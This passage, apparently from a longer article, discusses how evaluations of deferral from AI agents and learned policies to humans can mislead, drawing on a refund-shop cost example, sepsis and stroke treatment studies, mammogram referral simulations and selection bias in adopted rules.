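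The pilot showed the correct direction of the effect but overstated the gain. Undoing the last action looked best in the pilot, where it added 4.7 points, but it added at most 2.1 points on the full set of 202 tasks. Picking the best of several settings on only 50 tasks may explain part of the drop. The estimate of $d$ was also unreliable, because the agent could solve only about five of those 50 tasks without help. The interventions were automatic, so a clerk who takes over and finishes the task might spoil fewer runs.

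A study of reminders also shows that the people most likely to fail may not benefit most from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyzes an experiment that sent some of over 53,000 college students reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental, while targeting those with intermediate chances worked best. The preferred policy reminded half of the students and achieved about 75% of the total benefit.

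Picking cases by predicted failure can still be reasonable if nobody can estimate the benefit accurately. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that targeting by benefit works much better when those estimates are accurate, but that most of the trials it examines lack the data to produce them. Either way, the evaluator has to measure how much humans improve the cases they receive, such as by randomizing a few handovers.

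### What the success rate leaves out

According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, evaluators commonly judge deferral rules only by their prediction errors. This leaves out the human's time and the customer's wait. Evaluators who look only at failing runs also miss the harm deferral does to runs that were going well.

Suppose the machine alone would succeed on 700 of 1,000 refunds. A new rule defers 200 of the 300 that would have failed, and clerks rescue 80 of them. It also defers 100 that would have succeeded, and 30 of those now fail. With the shop's usual costs of 20 euros for a failed refund, 4 for a clerk's step and 1 for each of two changes of control, the result is:

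| What the evaluator counts | Net benefit in euros |
| --- | --- |
| Rescued refunds only | 1,600 |
| Rescued and spoiled refunds | 1,000 |
| Both, minus clerks' time and changes of control | −800 |

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) accounts for the human's time by adding a consultation fee to the expert's prediction error, but a fixed fee per case leaves out the delay that each deferral causes for other people. In the earlier queue with one clerk, going from five to nine deferred customers an hour raises total customer time from 60 to 540 minutes per hour. The four extra deferrals add an average of 120 minutes each, twice the 60 minutes that the average customer then spends there.

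Harm to successful runs is easier to control. Li and colleagues set their monitor's trigger to limit the share of successful runs it disturbs, and found that a tight limit worked better than intervening more often.

Ignoring labor costs makes deferral look better only when it is compared with a machine that works alone. In a workplace where humans used to do everything, it makes deferral look worse, because the labor the machine saves isn't counted. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system that refers uncertain mammograms to a radiologist. In one configuration, the AI handled 63% of the images by itself, a large benefit that accuracy figures do not measure.

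### Overestimates in medicine

Medicine has the best-documented cases of inflated off-policy estimates. The most prominent dispute is over the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis treatment policy that appeared to outperform doctors in hospital records. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), Jeter and colleagues showed in 2019 that the policy depended on how its designers divided patients into states, and that its apparent advantage came partly from the evaluation method.

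The designers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that importance weights use only the stretches where doctor and policy agree. They saw no sign that this favored the policy by selecting the least sick patients, but acknowledged that both their estimate and its confidence interval might be biased.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar policy and found strong signs that its estimated value was exaggerated. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounting later outcomes. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30, which matched the actual death rate of 21%. A value of about 50 would mean that nobody died. The model-based estimate for the learned policy reached 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

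They also tested an informal method that compares death rates by the gap between the doctor's dose and the recommended one. Deaths were lowest where the doctor's dose matched the learned policy's, but the same pattern appeared when the recommendation was a random dose or no treatment, because sicker patients received larger doses and died more often. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the learned policy is good. Running an obviously bad policy through the same evaluation is an easy and useful check. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) likewise includes both the AI Clinician and a policy that never gives drugs.

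More recently, Rhee repeated the stroke analysis described earlier, using outcomes after one year instead of three months. The apparent gain over doctors fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004 after the same kind of adjustment for each patient's condition on admission.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) traces one source of error to how researchers prepare records. Many combine everything that happened within an interval, such as four hours, into a single step. In real records of insulin treatment, this reversed the apparent order of cause and effect for over 70% of the pairs in which a glucose reading and the resulting dose change fell in the same interval. Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients and ran them in the simulator. For policies trained on combined data, fitted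 Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. With the original timing, the predictions were fairly accurate.

A log of shared control can have the same problem. If it keeps one row per hour, a clerk who took over because a customer became angry may appear to have taken over before the anger began.

The errors in these medical studies inflate the estimated value of the machine's policy. That policy would have replaced the doctors' recorded decisions with its own, so overestimating the policy understates the value of leaving decisions to doctors. The studies therefore show how an evaluation can exaggerate the benefit of a proposed change, but they are not direct evidence that evaluations exaggerate the benefit of deferral.

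### Offline estimates against live results

Researchers rarely test these policies on people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records and found that 45 relied only on historical data, two used a simulator and three ran a trial with humans.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) combined an offline estimate with an experiment. The offline estimate, made with self-normalized weights on the records of 6,928 patients, was significantly higher for the AI's policy than for the doctors' decisions. But among patients with widely differing treatment options, the estimate for the AI's policy was slightly below the doctors' and much less favorable than for the other patients.

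They then gave 228 physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time, and those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Always following the recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 32% of the time. Physicians who saw it clearly did much better than that, often by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one.

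An offline estimate of the AI's own policy would therefore have understated how well physicians do with its advice in hard cases. The experiment does not test the favorable overall estimate, because it used only complex cases and measured expert ratings instead of survival.

After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism of work on refugee matching, one of the teams they had criticized produced new estimates that did not rely on a model. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) then reported a benefit in practice. So a flawed evaluation can exaggerate the value of a method that works.

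The mammogram study leaves much about deferral untested. On past images, the AI alone detected a share of cancers 2.6 percentage points lower than an individual radiologist did, while the referral system's share was 2.6 points higher. Because the simulation reused old readings, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the uncertain images. It also compared the system with one radiologist before the consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes a similar limit in a simulated referral system that used only the first reader's decision, although the German screening program normally uses two readers.

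### When deferral looks worse than it is

Some errors make deferral look worse than it is, as the raw success rates did in the example with easy and hard cases. Gottesman and colleagues describe a medical version of this problem, in which aggressive treatment can seem to cause deaths because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

An evaluation with a short outcome window can also miss harm that humans prevent. Suppose clerks' checks prevent 15 payment disputes per 100 deferred requests, and each dispute would have cost 60 euros. The benefit is 900 euros, and the clerks' steps and changes of control cost 600 euros. If only three of those disputes would have come up within the 30 days the log covers, the evaluator sees a benefit of 180 euros and concludes that deferral loses money. Following a random sample of tasks for longer would reveal the mistake.

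Overestimates are also easier to notice than underestimates. Suppose two rules have estimated gains of +4 and −4 points. With the standard error and spread of true gains used earlier, their expected true gains are +0.8 and −0.8. The shop adopts the first rule and will probably gain less than estimated. It rejects the second, so it never learns that the estimate was probably about 3 points too low. Live tests would therefore reveal mostly overestimates even if the estimates were too low as often as too high.

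This cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the mistakes never make deferral look worse. These include scoring handovers as successes and, when the alternative is the machine alone, ignoring the clerk's failures or her wages. Comparisons with the machine alone therefore probably usually overstate what deferral is worth. Raw success rates do not generally overstate it, because the human gets harder cases, and their effect can easily outweigh the other errors.

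The shop could measure the effect of selection by running a few rejected rules, chosen at random, on a small share of low-risk tasks. If rejected rules do better than predicted and adopted ones do worse, selection explains at least part of the shortfall. If both do worse than predicted, the evaluation method overestimates the rules' value.
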